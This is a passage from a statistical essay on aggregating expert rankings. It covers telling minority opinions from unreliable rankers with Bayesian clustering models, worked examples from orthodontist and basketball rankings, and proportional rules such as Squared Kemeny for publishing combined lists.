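The first number is larger by (p − q)(2q − 1), which is always positive. Careless rankers therefore disagree with each other more than with careful ones. Dissenters who are careful but have a different ordering in mind will be closer to each other than to the majority. The table uses p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, and assumes that the second opinion reverses half of the pairs.

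| Dissenters | Two dissenters disagree on | A dissenter and a majority ranker disagree on | Two majority rankers disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, same ordering as the majority | 48% of pairs | 44% | 32% |
| Careful, different ordering | 32% | 50% | 32% |

This comparison can mislead if the analyst picks the dissenters by their distance from the majority and then compares those same lists with each other. Suppose the majority ranking is ABCD. Random lists that differ from it on at least four of the six pairs differ from each other on only about two pairs on average. They seem to share an opinion because the analyst selected them all for being close to the reverse order, DCBA. It is safer to pick the dissenters using some of the entities and compare them on the others.

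The orthodontists' data can help tell a minority opinion from unreliable ranking, because each expert ranked several separate sets of patients. Li, Yi and Liu print 15 experts' rankings of two sets, A and H. Four of the experts place patient A12 third or fourth out of twelve, while nine place that patient tenth or lower. To check whether the four also stand apart in set H, we can use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. In set H, the average correlation is 0.72 among the four, 0.62 between the four and the nine, and 0.51 among the nine. If the four had a different ordering in mind, the nine should agree with each other more than with the four, but they agree less. This looks like a difference in reliability, with the four as the more reliable rankers. An analyst who saw only the rankings of A12 might have concluded that the four were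 less reliable. The sample is small, though, and the experts could still disagree about a feature that matters for A12 but for no patient in set H.

### When agreement misleads

When only one ranker holds a minority opinion, that person's list will look much like a careless one, however careful they are, because nobody else's list resembles it. If 2 percent of people hold an opinion and 30 people submit rankings, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of the 30 holds it, but in about three quarters of those cases only one does.

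Dissenters can also agree because they copied each other. Copied lists are often more alike than independent ones, since independent rankers with the same opinion still differ in the details. Under the Mallows model with α/n = 1, two members of a group would submit identical rankings of twelve entities about once in 3,200 times. Several identical long lists are therefore a reason to check where the rankers got them.

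A shared mistake is harder to detect. If four rankers misread the instructions and rank the entities from worst to best, they will look like a group with the opposite opinion. Their rankings will also differ in the details, as independent rankings should. When one group's ranking is almost exactly the reverse of another's, it is worth checking that everyone understood the instructions.

Two groups found by a mixture model are evidence of two opinions only if their central orderings differ, because the groups may share an ordering and differ only in noise. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) studies populations in which experts vote close to a consensus and other voters follow the same consensus with more noise. It presents an algorithm that separates the two kinds of ranking with high probability.

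### Comparing BARCM with BARCW

BARCM can attribute an unusual list only to a different opinion, while BARCW can attribute it only to low reliability. An analyst can run both and compare each ranker's BARCM group and BARCW weight.

| BARCM groups | BARCW weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One group | Unequal | Differences in reliability |
| A second sizable group | Lower than in the largest group | A minority opinion |
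| Many tiny groups | Low | Careless rankers or isolated opinions |

The football experts fit the first row, and the 69 orthodontists fit the other two. BARCM divided the orthodontists into 24 groups. The three largest had 19, 9 and 6 members, and the other 35 experts were in groups of four or fewer. The BARCW weights were highest in the largest group, intermediate in the next two and low in the small groups. Li and colleagues conclude that about half of the experts hold one of three opinions and that the others disagree because their individual reliability is low. As support, they cite the small normalised distance between the two models' overall lists, 0.047, which means that the lists order about 270 of the 5,778 pairs of patients differently.

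Careless rankers could produce this many small groups. Suppose the patients' underlying scores have a variance of 2, the prior uses the same variance, and we ignore the patients' measured traits. BARCM models every ranker with a noise variance of 1. If a ranker shares a large group's ordering but actually has a noise variance above about 2.6, that ranker's hidden scores will fit a new group better than the correct one. The new group's advantage may be small for each patient, but it adds up over 108 patients.

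Low weights don't necessarily mean that the experts are unreliable. In the simulation with three opinions and equally reliable rankers, BARCW also gave the smaller groups lower weights, so we would expect minority opinions to produce middling weights like those of the groups of nine and six. The low weights in the small groups would be just as likely if each of those experts held an unusual opinion as if they ranked unreliably.

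The short distance between the two overall lists is also weak evidence, because 35 unusual opinions that point in different directions would largely cancel out in both lists, as errors do.

Earlier research on the same panel helps show how unreliable these experts could have been. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2014), in *Reliability assessment and correlation analysis of evaluating orthodontic treatment outcome*, had the 69 orthodontists assess the 108 patients six times, using plaster casts, X-rays and photographs separately and in combination. The 13,873 correlations they calculated between pairs of experts ranged from −0.08 to 0.85. About 90 percent were above 0.4, which leaves roughly 1,390 at or below it.

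If the 35 experts in small groups had ranked at random, their correlations with everyone would have been close to zero. That would affect 1,785 pairs of experts in a single assessment, more than all the low correlations Song and colleagues found in six assessments. So these experts cannot all have been guessing, though they could have been noisier than the rest. With the same variance of 2 in the patients' scores, the hidden scores of two rankers with the highest BARCW weight would have a correlation of 0.8, and two rankers with the lowest weight would still have a correlation of 0.5.

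Li and colleagues also suggest that experts in the small groups may have used information outside the measured traits, which come from the PAR index, a standard score for the alignment of the teeth and the fit of the bite. *Subjective and objective analysis of orthodontic expert consensus* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared the same panel's judgments with a longer list of measurements. The judgments also correlated with features that the PAR index leaves out, including how well neighbouring and opposing teeth touch, the angle of the front teeth to the skull and the position of the lower lip. Thirteen measurements together explained about 70 percent of the variation in the experts' scores.

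The panel in that study judged casts and X-rays together. Li and colleagues describe their rankings only as judgments of the patients' teeth records, so their experts may not have seen the X-rays. But the contacts between teeth are also visible on casts. An expert who cared unusually strongly about them could easily look unreliable, because BARCM's usual settings allow for much larger differences over measured traits than over anything else. Chen and colleagues' results show that experts used this information, but not that they disagreed about its importance.

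Low reliability probably explains some of the 21 small groups, since it would be surprising if 35 senior specialists held 21 distinct opinions. The evidence doesn't show that it explains most of them. All the specialists had at least ten years of clinical experience, according to Chen and colleagues. For each set, they picked the best four cases and the worst four, then ordered the cases within each third, and finally moved cases between thirds where necessary. This procedure should have reduced careless errors.

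### Modelling opinion and reliability together

A model can also allow for both explanations at once. WAND, which Johnson and colleagues used on the Dutch psychologists, does this by giving each ranker an indicator w that is either 1 or 0. It then raises every strength in the Plackett-Luce formula to the power w:

P(ABCD) = λ_A^w/(λ_A^w + λ_B^w + λ_C^w + λ_D^w) × λ_B^w/(λ_B^w + λ_C^w + λ_D^w) × λ_C^w/(λ_C^w + λ_D^w)

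If w is 1, this is the ordinary Plackett-Luce model. If w is 0, all the strengths become 1, so every ordering is equally likely and the ranker's list contains no information. The analyst chooses a prior probability p that each ranker is informative. WAND places these rankers in a Dirichlet-process mixture, so an unusual list can come from another group or from a random ranker.

A single unusual list isn't enough to tell a minority opinion from an unreliable ranking. Suppose nine rankers submit ABCD and one submits DBCA. A random ranker submits DBCA with probability 1/24. A ranker in a new group also submits it with probability 1/24 on average, because the prior is the same for every entity before the group has any members. Both explanations fit the list equally well, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. With p = 0.5 and a concentration parameter γ of 1, a new group has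 a prior probability of one in ten, so the dissenter is ten times as likely to be random as to hold a separate opinion.

This helps to explain why WAND, as Johnson and colleagues warn, tends to declare rankers uninformative before it forms a new group.

If dissenters share an opinion, one member of the group submitting DBCA makes it more likely that another will, while a random ranker's chance of submitting it stays at 1/24. The next table shows how much better a shared opinion explains several identical lists than random ranking does. It uses Johnson and colleagues' prior for the strengths but leaves out WAND's grouping of the entities.

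| Rankers who submit DBCA | Probability under a shared opinion, relative to random ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 126 |

Even a factor of 126 may not be enough. In the ten-ranker example with γ = 1, if the six majority rankers are already in one group, the prior probability that the other four form a group of their own is 1 in 840. Comparing only the explanations that all four are random and that all four share a second opinion gives these results:

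| Prior probability that each ranker is informative | More probable explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Four random rankers | 7 to 1 |
| 0.75 | A second opinion | 12 to 1 |
| 0.9 | A second opinion | 990 to 1 |

The same ten lists can therefore support either conclusion, depending on how much the analyst trusted the rankers beforehand. Longer lists can provide much stronger evidence. If the lists had twelve entities and four of the lists were identical, the factor would be about 70 billion instead of 126, and any reasonable prior would lead to the same answer. Real lists are less similar than this, so they provide weaker evidence.

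In simulations, Johnson and colleagues found that the indicators were fairly sensitive to p when there were few rankings, but the groups were much less sensitive. They advise against placing too much confidence in the rankers beforehand, but the ten-ranker example shows that too little confidence can also be a problem when the lists are short. It seems best to try several values of p and to be suspicious of any group that appears at only some of them.

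The indicator can also pick up mild dissent. Among the psychologists, the probability of being informative fell for eight people whose preferences differed slightly from those of the others. A low value means that the model fits the ranker's list poorly, which doesn't show that the ranker was careless.

### Thirty-four rankings of basketball teams

The best test of WAND on real data uses 34 rankings of the 30 National Basketball Association (NBA) teams in the 2011–12 season. Deng and colleagues had analysed them with BARD, which treats all rankers as one group whose members vary in quality. Six are complete rankings from professional sources. The other 28 come from amateurs, who each listed their top eight teams and described how closely they followed the league.

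Johnson and colleagues found a probability of 0.80 that there were two groups of rankers, 0.17 that there were three, and about zero that there was only one. The next table shows how the rankers were grouped.

| Self-description | Rankers | Group 1 | Group 2 | Neither | Average probability of being informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Avid fan | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
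| Fan | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Infrequent watcher | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Not interested | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.34 |

Two fans were in neither group. One was informative but about equally likely to belong to either group. The other fan and the six uninterested people were probably uninformative.

The analysis used the self-descriptions to set p, from 0.9 for professionals down to 0.1 for people who were not interested, so the last column partly reflects what the researchers assumed. However, Johnson (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling and Analysis of Ranked Data*, repeated the analysis with p = 0.5 for everyone and again found two groups, similar in membership to the original ones. Only two of the rankers whose probability had been below 0.25 rose above it. The division into groups therefore doesn't depend on the self-descriptions.

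The members of group 2 agree with each other and differ from the rest, so they pass the test for a minority opinion and aren't just a noisier version of group 1. Both groups rank the Miami Heat first, but group 1 ranks the Oklahoma City Thunder second, while group 2 ranks the Los Angeles Lakers second and the Boston Celtics third. Based on the estimated strengths, a member of group 1 ranks the Thunder above the Lakers with a probability of about 85 percent, and a member of group 2 ranks the Lakers above the Thunder with a probability of about 95 percent.

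Their agreement probably comes from knowing less about the current season. The Lakers and Celtics had won more championships than any other teams, so people who rarely watched basketball would have heard of them. Below third place, group 2 hardly distinguishes between teams. Its strengths for the teams in fourth to eleventh place are all between 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 3.18 for the Heat. The Thunder's eleventh place therefore mostly reflects the group's lack of a strong view of them.

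The season's results support this explanation. Group 1's top 16 includes 15 of the 16 teams that reached the playoffs. Group 2's includes 11, while a random list would include 8.5 on average. Part of the gap may come from the amateurs' shorter lists, because anyone who listed only eight teams left the rest unranked. Short lists don't affect the very top of the rankings, and group 1's top two, the Heat and the Thunder, were that season's finalists.

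Johnson suggests that BARD may not suit these data because it assumes a single group. That assumption does seem wrong, but BARD still identified 15 of the 16 playoff teams, while WAND's overall list, which averages over both groups, identified 13. Reducing the influence of the less informed rankers, even though they agreed with each other, was the right choice for predicting which teams are good but would have been a mistake in a study of which teams the public admires.

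### Evidence from outside the rankings

The playoff results and the self-descriptions showed that group 2 knew less about basketball, which the rankings alone could not have shown. Similar information can help in other cases.

Having a person rank the same items twice measures their reliability without comparing them to anyone else. In *Impact of orthodontic-induced facial morphology changes on aesthetic evaluation*, ten orthodontists rated some photographs twice. The correlation between each orthodontist's two sets of ratings ranged from 0.527 to 0.903, so even specialists can differ a lot in consistency.

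These correlations also show how much two rankers with the same opinion should agree. If their self-correlations are r_1 and r_2, and their errors are independent, the correlation between them should be about √(r_1 r_2). For the least and most consistent orthodontists, this is √(0.527 × 0.903), or about 0.69. If two rankers each have a self-correlation of 0.9 but a correlation of only 0.4 with each other, random error can't explain the gap. The same comparison works for a lone dissenter, whom no clustering method can distinguish from a careless ranker. Someone who gives nearly the same unusual ranking twice probably holds a different opinion.

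Consistency doesn't imply accuracy, however. In *Performance of dental students, orthodontic residents, and orthodontists*, participants classified ten scans of the palate twice, two weeks apart. The orthodontists' rank correlations with their own earlier answers were all above 0.7, while those of the five students ranged from 0.30 to 1.0. The student with a correlation of 1.0 could have made the same mistakes both times.

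The 69 orthodontists already have something close to repeat rankings. Song and colleagues found that grades based on casts and X-rays had a correlation of 0.96 with grades based on casts, X-rays and photographs, so the two assessments were nearly equivalent. If an expert in one of BARCM's small groups ranked patients in the same unusual way both times, that would be good evidence of a real opinion. If the unusual placements changed, low reliability would be the better explanation. This check would require no new data and would probably be more informative than another clustering model.

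Known outcomes can show whether unusual rankers are less accurate. Li and colleagues found that the seven football experts BARCW rated as reliable had an average prediction accuracy of 0.589, compared with 0.550 for the other six. But outcomes are useful only when the rankers are trying to predict or estimate the same thing. For example, no later result could show whether an orthodontist is right to care more about a patient's profile than about the bite.

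The analyst can ask the rankers for their reasons. It is best to ask each person separately and before anyone sees the groups, since people can easily invent a justification for a list they made carelessly. The analyst can also test a stated reason. An orthodontist who claims to care most about the bite should rank new patients with better bites higher, and so should other members of the same group. Asking which sources people used can reveal copying or a shared mistake.

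## Deciding what to publish once groups are found

Suppose the ten rankers in the running example do hold two opinions, with six behind ABCD and four behind DBCA. Two analysts who agree on these groups can still publish different lists if one wants the correct ordering and the other wants a list that partly satisfies everyone. Clustering shows how large each group is, but the analysts still have to decide how much weight each group should get.

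### How much each group should count

If a correct ordering exists, it makes sense to publish the list most likely to match it. If rankers make independent errors of the kind Condorcet assumed, this is the Kemeny list. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, adds that the Kemeny rule follows from variations of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for combining people's preferences.

The most likely ordering doesn't always begin with the entity most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best alternative. If the ten rankers share one correct ordering, and every ordering is equally likely before we see their rankings, then ABCD is the most likely ordering whenever the rankers order each pair correctly more than half the time. At 60 percent accuracy, A has a 58 percent chance of being best and B has 36 percent.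 At 54 percent accuracy, B is slightly ahead, with 40 percent to A's 38.

Finding groups is a reason to doubt this approach, because a group's size is evidence that its ranking is correct only if its members judged independently. If ten independent rankers, each correct 60 percent of the time, split six to four on the order of two items, the majority's order is 69 percent likely to be correct. If each group instead took its view from one shared source, the split is effectively one against one, and the probability is 50 percent.

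Majority rule can be justified even when there is no correct answer, because everyone's vote counts the same and the Kemeny list overrules as few pairwise votes as possible. Majority rule can also reward compromise. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government describes an election in which Purple stands between Blue and Red. Red beats Purple under plurality rule because Purple and Blue split the anti-Red vote, but Purple would beat either one head to head. B could play the same role among the ten rankers. If two of the six moved B to the top of their lists, B would beat both A and D by six votes to four. The six currently agree and form a majority, so they don't need to compromise.

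Under majority rule, the same people can lose every time. Publishing ABCD overrules 20 pairwise votes, all cast by the same four rankers, who each lose five of their six pairs. In the earlier population with five different lists, ABCD also overrules 20 votes, but nobody loses more than three pairs. An analyst who looked only at the total would think the two results equally fair.

The third standard is proportional influence, where a group with 40 percent of the rankers gets about 40 percent of the influence over the combined ranking. Lederer and colleagues give the example of someone who sorts hotels with 60 percent weight on price, 30 percent on reviews and 10 percent on location. The Kemeny rule would sort them by price alone, so the other two weights would have no effect. Proportional influence also seems reasonable for friends making a joint list of restaurants. It makes much less sense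 if the smaller group is wrong, as can happen when doctors disagree about a diagnosis, because the combined ranking would then partly reflect a mistake.

### One list with the split beside it

The simplest option is to keep the single list and print the groups' positions next to it:

| Entity | Published position | Position for the six | Position for the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
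| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |

This takes very little work and suits a decision that needs one list. Readers can see that the groups disagree about A and D, and that everyone puts B above C.

Marking the contested pairs without giving the groups is less useful. Ouaguenouni and colleagues mention Pol.is, an online deliberation platform that highlights the proposals with the narrowest voting margins as well as those with broad agreement. Readers can't tell from narrow margins whether the same people are on the same side each time, so the published result also needs to include each group's size and ordering.

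For lists as long as the orthodontists', marking every contested pair is impractical, and most pairs don't affect any decision. It's better to mark only the contested pairs on opposite sides of a cutoff, such as a funded project and an unfunded one that a sizable group would have swapped.

### One list per group

Publishing a separate list for each group loses the least information and avoids the need to decide how much each group counts. Readers who know which group they agree with can use that group's list. For example, a basketball fan might prefer the list from people who follow the current season.

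Each list should include the group's size and credible intervals for the positions. Otherwise, an ordering estimated from six people will look as reliable as one estimated from sixty. Rankers who fit no sizable group should be reported on a separate line. In the orthodontist study, they made up about half the panel, and publishing only three lists would have left them out.

Separate lists don't help much when someone has to choose a single option. If two groups of doctors rank transplant patients differently, the hospital still has to choose one patient for each organ. But the lists do show whoever makes the final choice which alternatives are acceptable to both groups.

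### BARCM's combined list

Li, Yi and Liu produce a single list from BARCM by averaging the underlying scores over all the rankers:

combined score of entity i = (1/m) × Σ_j μ_i^(j)

Here m is the number of rankers and μ_i^(j) is the estimated score of entity i for ranker j. Members of a group share their scores, so this equals the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size. The average can still hide the split between groups, even though it seems fair and uses all of the model's estimates about them.

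Suppose the six have scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for A, B, C and D, and the four have the same scores for D, B, C and A. The combined scores are 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B, −0.5 for C and −0.3 for D. This gives BADC, the same order as Borda, which none of the rankers holds. A's score of 0.3 could also suggest that everyone considers A slightly above average.

Weighting groups by size doesn't guarantee influence in proportion to size either. BARCM assumes the same amount of noise in every group, so it can only fit very close agreement within a group by spacing that group's scores further apart. If the four agreed so closely that their scores were twice as large, the combined list would be BDAC, with D above A even though six of the ten rankers put A first and D last.

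The orthodontists' combined list has patient H3 in fourth place, just above A1, the patient on whom the three main groups disagreed. The groups also disagree about H3. The largest puts H3 second, and the other two leave H3 out of their top fives. Readers can't see this disagreement in the combined list, but they can see it in the three groups' lists, which Li and colleagues print beside it. Just over half of the combined list's weight comes from experts outside these three groups.

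### The Squared Kemeny rule

Kemeny also proposed the mean rule, which minimises the sum of the *squared* distances to the rankers' lists. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick dismissed it in 1978 because it doesn't follow pairwise majorities, and later researchers almost entirely ignored it. Lederer and colleagues revived it as the *Squared Kemeny rule*.

For the ten rankers, the rule minimises 6 d₁² + 4 d₂², where d₁ is the distance from ABCD and d₂ the distance from DBCA. The two lists disagree on five pairs, and any published list has to go against one group or the other on each of them. There's no reason to reverse B and C, since that would go against everyone. The only question is how to divide the five disputed pairs:

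| d₁ | d₂ | 6 d₁² + 4 d₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 150 |

Because of the squaring, the last few pairs a group loses add the most to its total. Starting from ABCD, conceding one pair to the four lowers their total from 100 to 64 and raises the six's total from 0 to 6. A second concession lowers the four's total by 28 and raises the six's by 18. A third would lower the four's total by 20 and raise the six's by 30, so the rule stops at two. The six get their way on three of the five disputed pairs (60 percent) and the four on two (40 percent), in proportion to their numbers.

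The same thing happens with any two lists, apart from rounding. Lederer and colleagues ranked six hotels in New Haven by price and by user score, and the two rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With 70 percent of the weight on price, the Squared Kemeny list matched the price ranking on seven of these pairs and the user-score ranking on three. They also prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule with this property that meets three standard conditions. The rule must treat all entities alike. When two populations have results in common, merging them must give exactly those results. And a population with enough weight must be able to decide the outcome of a merger.

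In the ten-ranker example, BADC, ADBC and BCAD tie at 60. The rule gives no way to choose among them, although they don't all have the same entity at the top. Anyone using the rule therefore needs a way to break ties that suits the purpose of the list.

The guarantee is weaker with more than two lists. For six entities, the Squared Kemeny list can be the exact reverse of a list with as much as 17 percent of the weight. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) gives a smaller example with five entities and four lists, weighted 10, 30, 30 and 30 percent. The fair share for the 10 percent list is agreement on one of the ten pairs of entities, but the Squared Kemeny list agrees with it on none.

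Lederer's remedy is the *Proportional Sequential Borda rule*. It places the Borda winner first, removes it, and reduces each list's weight according to how much that list contributed to the win. It then repeats this with the remaining entities. Among the ten rankers, B wins first with support from everyone. A comes second, which uses up the remaining weight of the six. The four then decide the order of C and D, so the result is BADC. Lederer proves that under this rule, a list with a share α of the weight agrees with the result on at least a share α of all pairs, rounded down to a whole number.

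This guarantee is almost useless for raw data, because real rankers seldom submit identical lists. If 69 people each rank twelve entities differently, each list is guaranteed agreement on only 66/69 of a pair, which rounds down to zero. Lederer also has a rule with a guarantee for groups whose lists differ, but it counts agreement on a pair if any member of the group orders that pair the same way as the combined ranking. When a group's lists vary, the combined ranking can easily meet this guarantee without giving the group much.

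An analyst who has already found the groups can get around this by applying the rule to the groups' estimated orderings, weighted by group size, instead of to the raw lists. A group of 19 out of 69 then has a claim to 18 of the 66 pairs. Having fewer lists to combine also makes the Squared Kemeny rule practical. It is hard to compute in general, but Lederer and colleagues' program worked reasonably well for up to 80 entities with three to five input lists. However, this approach treats the estimated orderings and memberships as certain, so it's worth repeating the calculation for a sample of the posterior draws.

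### Protecting groups at the top of the list

A group gains little from its fair share of pairs if all of them are near the bottom of the ranking. *Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with 300 alternatives, where each voter approves 100. Half of the voters approve the first 100, 30 percent the next 100 and 20 percent the last 100. Sorting by number of approvals puts the smallest group's first approved alternative at position 201. In a proportional ranking, every top segment has a fair mixture, so the top ten would contain five alternatives approved by the largest group, three by the second and two by the smallest.

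They define a group's *justifiable demand* on the top k places as

min(⌊α k⌋, λ)

Here α is the group's share of the voters, λ is the number of alternatives that all its members approve, and the brackets mean rounding down. A group with 25 percent of the voters and three shared choices can claim one of the top four places, two of the top eight and three of the top twelve. *Dynamic Proportional Rankings* (2021) applies a related measure to live question-and-answer sessions, based on how far down the list a group must read to find a given number of its choices.

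Sometimes no ranking can satisfy every group's claim. In one of Skowron and colleagues' examples, each of six voters approves one or two of three alternatives, and under any ranking some group of three voters gets only two thirds of what it can claim from the top two places. Their groups can overlap, so one voter may belong to several with competing claims.

For full rankings, the usual protection applies to *solid coalitions*, which are groups whose members all rank the same set of entities above everything else. Such a group is entitled to ⌊αk⌋ of the top k places for its set. Among the ten rankers, the six are entitled to one of the top two places for A, and the four to one of the top three for D. ABCD violates the second requirement because it puts D fourth, and BCAD, one of the lists that tied under the Squared Kemeny rule, violates the first because it puts A third.

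Solid coalitions are fragile, which is a problem when opinion groups are estimated from noisy lists. Suppose 30 of 100 rankers put P, Q and R above everything else except S, which half of them rank first and half rank last. The 30 are not a solid coalition for P, Q and R. The 15 who rank S last are, but they are guaranteed only one of the top ten places, whereas a solid coalition of 30 would be guaranteed three. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) strengthens the guarantee so that a group loses at most one place for each outside entity that disrupts its agreement. The 30 would then keep two of their three places. A guarantee with a smaller penalty could not always be satisfied.

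They also give fast methods that meet the stronger guarantee at every list length. One repeatedly runs *Ordered Phragmén*, in which each ranker steadily fills their favourite remaining entity, and entities are ranked in the order they fill. After each run, the method puts the last entity to fill in the lowest open place on the published list and deletes it from the next run. For the ten rankers, A fills first in the first run, then D, and C fills last. The repeated runs give ADBC.

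Groups may care more about keeping something out of the top places than about getting something in. In that case, the rankers can steadily veto their lowest remaining entity, and the list is filled from the bottom up as entities collect enough vetoes. D takes last place because six rankers veto it, followed by A and then C, so the published list is BCAD. Micha and Kizilkaya show that, for strong versions of the two kinds of protection, a list protects groups against what they dislike exactly when the reversed list represents them under reversed preferences.

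So each of the three tied lists has a rule of its own, and they give different shortlists:

| List | Rule that produces it | Top two |
|---|---|---|
| BADC | Borda, Proportional Sequential Borda | Everyone's second choice and the majority's favourite |
| ADBC | Repeated Ordered Phragmén | Each group's favourite, which is also the other group's last choice |
| BCAD | Simultaneous vetoes | Nobody's favourite and nobody's last choice |

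If a funder will pay for both projects on the shortlist, ADBC seems best, since each group gets the project it wants most. If a director will later pick one of the two for everybody, BCAD is safer. All three lists are equally far from both groups' orderings, so the Kendall distance can't be used to choose between them.

Groups can be better protected if the length of the shortlist is known beforehand. Treating each ranker's top few entities as approved gives different guarantees, some of which conflict with the protection of solid coalitions when both must hold at every length. For a fixed length, Micha and Kizilkaya's method satisfies strong versions of both, but it becomes very slow as the shortlist grows. A hiring committee with exactly three posts can therefore protect groups better than one that doesn't know how many candidates will accept.

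### Rankers who act together

Giving groups influence also gives people a reason to pose as a group. Under the Kemeny rule, a minority facing a united majority gains nothing from fake accounts until they bring it to half of all rankers, whereas under a proportional rule every fake account helps a little. With 20 entities and two camps holding exactly opposite rankings, a camp that grows by one percentage point of the rankers gets its preferred order on about two more of the 190 pairs.

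Real rankers can exaggerate too. Suppose five people submit ABC and four submit BAC. The Squared Kemeny rule returns ABC, because its total of 4 is lower than BAC's 5. If one of the four submits BCA instead, the totals become 7 for ABC and 6 for BAC, so BAC wins. That person gets the list they wanted by pretending to dislike A more than they do. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can be manipulated this way. The Kemeny rule would still return ABC here, and it is generally harder to manipulate.

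This is a good reason to avoid proportional rules where rankers have a lot to gain and can see how others are likely to vote. It doesn't matter for criteria such as price and air quality, because nobody votes strategically in a ranking by price. When the rankers are people, verifying that each list comes from a different person and checking for copied lists before the analysis protect better than any choice of rule.

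Proportional rankings do help against a different tactic. Skowron and colleagues warn that on online platforms where anyone can add proposals, a small but very active group can flood the system and seem much more popular than it is. Under their formula, a group with 10 percent of the voters can claim one of the top ten places whether it has written ten proposals or a thousand.

### Shares of the sample and of the population

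BARCM's combined list weights the groups by their share of the sample. If the rankers are the whole electorate or the whole committee, nothing more is necessary. In a survey, the sample's shares may differ greatly from the population's. Even if the ten rankers were a random sample, a group of four would be compatible with a population share anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Across that range, the Squared Kemeny list could agree with the group of four on anywhere from one to four of the five disputed pairs, and the Kemeny list could be either group's.

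Volunteers and invited experts may differ from the population in ways that a larger sample won't fix. Suppose the six all live in the city and the four in the country, but only a fifth of the population lives in the city. Reweighting the two groups to 20 and 80 percent would change the Kemeny list from ABCD to DBCA. This correction works only if the analyst recorded the right trait and if the people who took part have similar opinions to those with the same trait who didn't.

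The groups' orderings depend much less on their shares than a combined list does. A survey that oversampled the city could still estimate both orderings well, which is another argument for publishing one list per group. If a combined list is necessary, it helps to say at what share the result would change. For example, "A stays first unless the second group is really a majority" is more useful to a reader than an unexplained 60/40 split.

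### When labels harden a division

People who read that they belong to "group 2" may start to defend its ordering or see the other group as opponents. Publishing the division can encourage this, because it places in-between rankers, such as someone who submits BADC, wholly in one group. Members of small groups are also easy to identify. On a panel of 13 experts, colleagues can probably guess who the three dissenters are.

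None of this seems a good enough reason to hide a split that affects a decision. People in the smaller group usually know that they disagree, and a single list that ignores them may annoy them more than a label would. When reporting the groups, it's better to describe each one by its ordering ("puts D first") than by its members' age or region, particularly if those traits only roughly match the groups. The report should include the rankers who fall between the groups and what the groups agree on, since even the Dutch psychologists' nearly opposite orderings ranked some pairs the same way. There is rarely any need to publish which group each person belongs to.

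### Which format for which purpose

| Purpose | What to publish | If there must be one list | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement of something with a correct answer | One list per group, until outside evidence favours one of them | Kemeny for the whole ordering; Borda may be better for finding the single best entity | Whether members of a group share a source; past accuracy |
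| Election | The official result, with the votes for each side | The rule that voters accepted beforehand | Whether a proportional rule would invite exaggeration |
| Shortlist | One list, with each group's positions beside it | A proportional ranking, or vetoes if avoiding last choices matters more | Whether the length is fixed, and whether all of the shortlist or only one entity will be chosen |
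| Survey of opinion | One list per group, with sizes adjusted to the population | Squared Kemeny or Proportional Sequential Borda on the groups' orderings | How people came to be in the sample |

Some cases belong in two rows. Experts who rank grant applications, for example, are partly estimating quality and partly expressing views about which research matters. For them, the shortlist row seems safer, because including one project favored by a mistaken minority usually does less harm than excluding a sound minority's projects every year.

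The organisers should choose the rule before anyone sees the groups. For the ten rankers, the Kemeny rule and repeated Ordered Phragmén put A first, while Borda's rule and the vetoes put B first. Each rule has a respectable argument behind it, so an organiser who already knows the results can find a principled reason for whichever winner they prefer.
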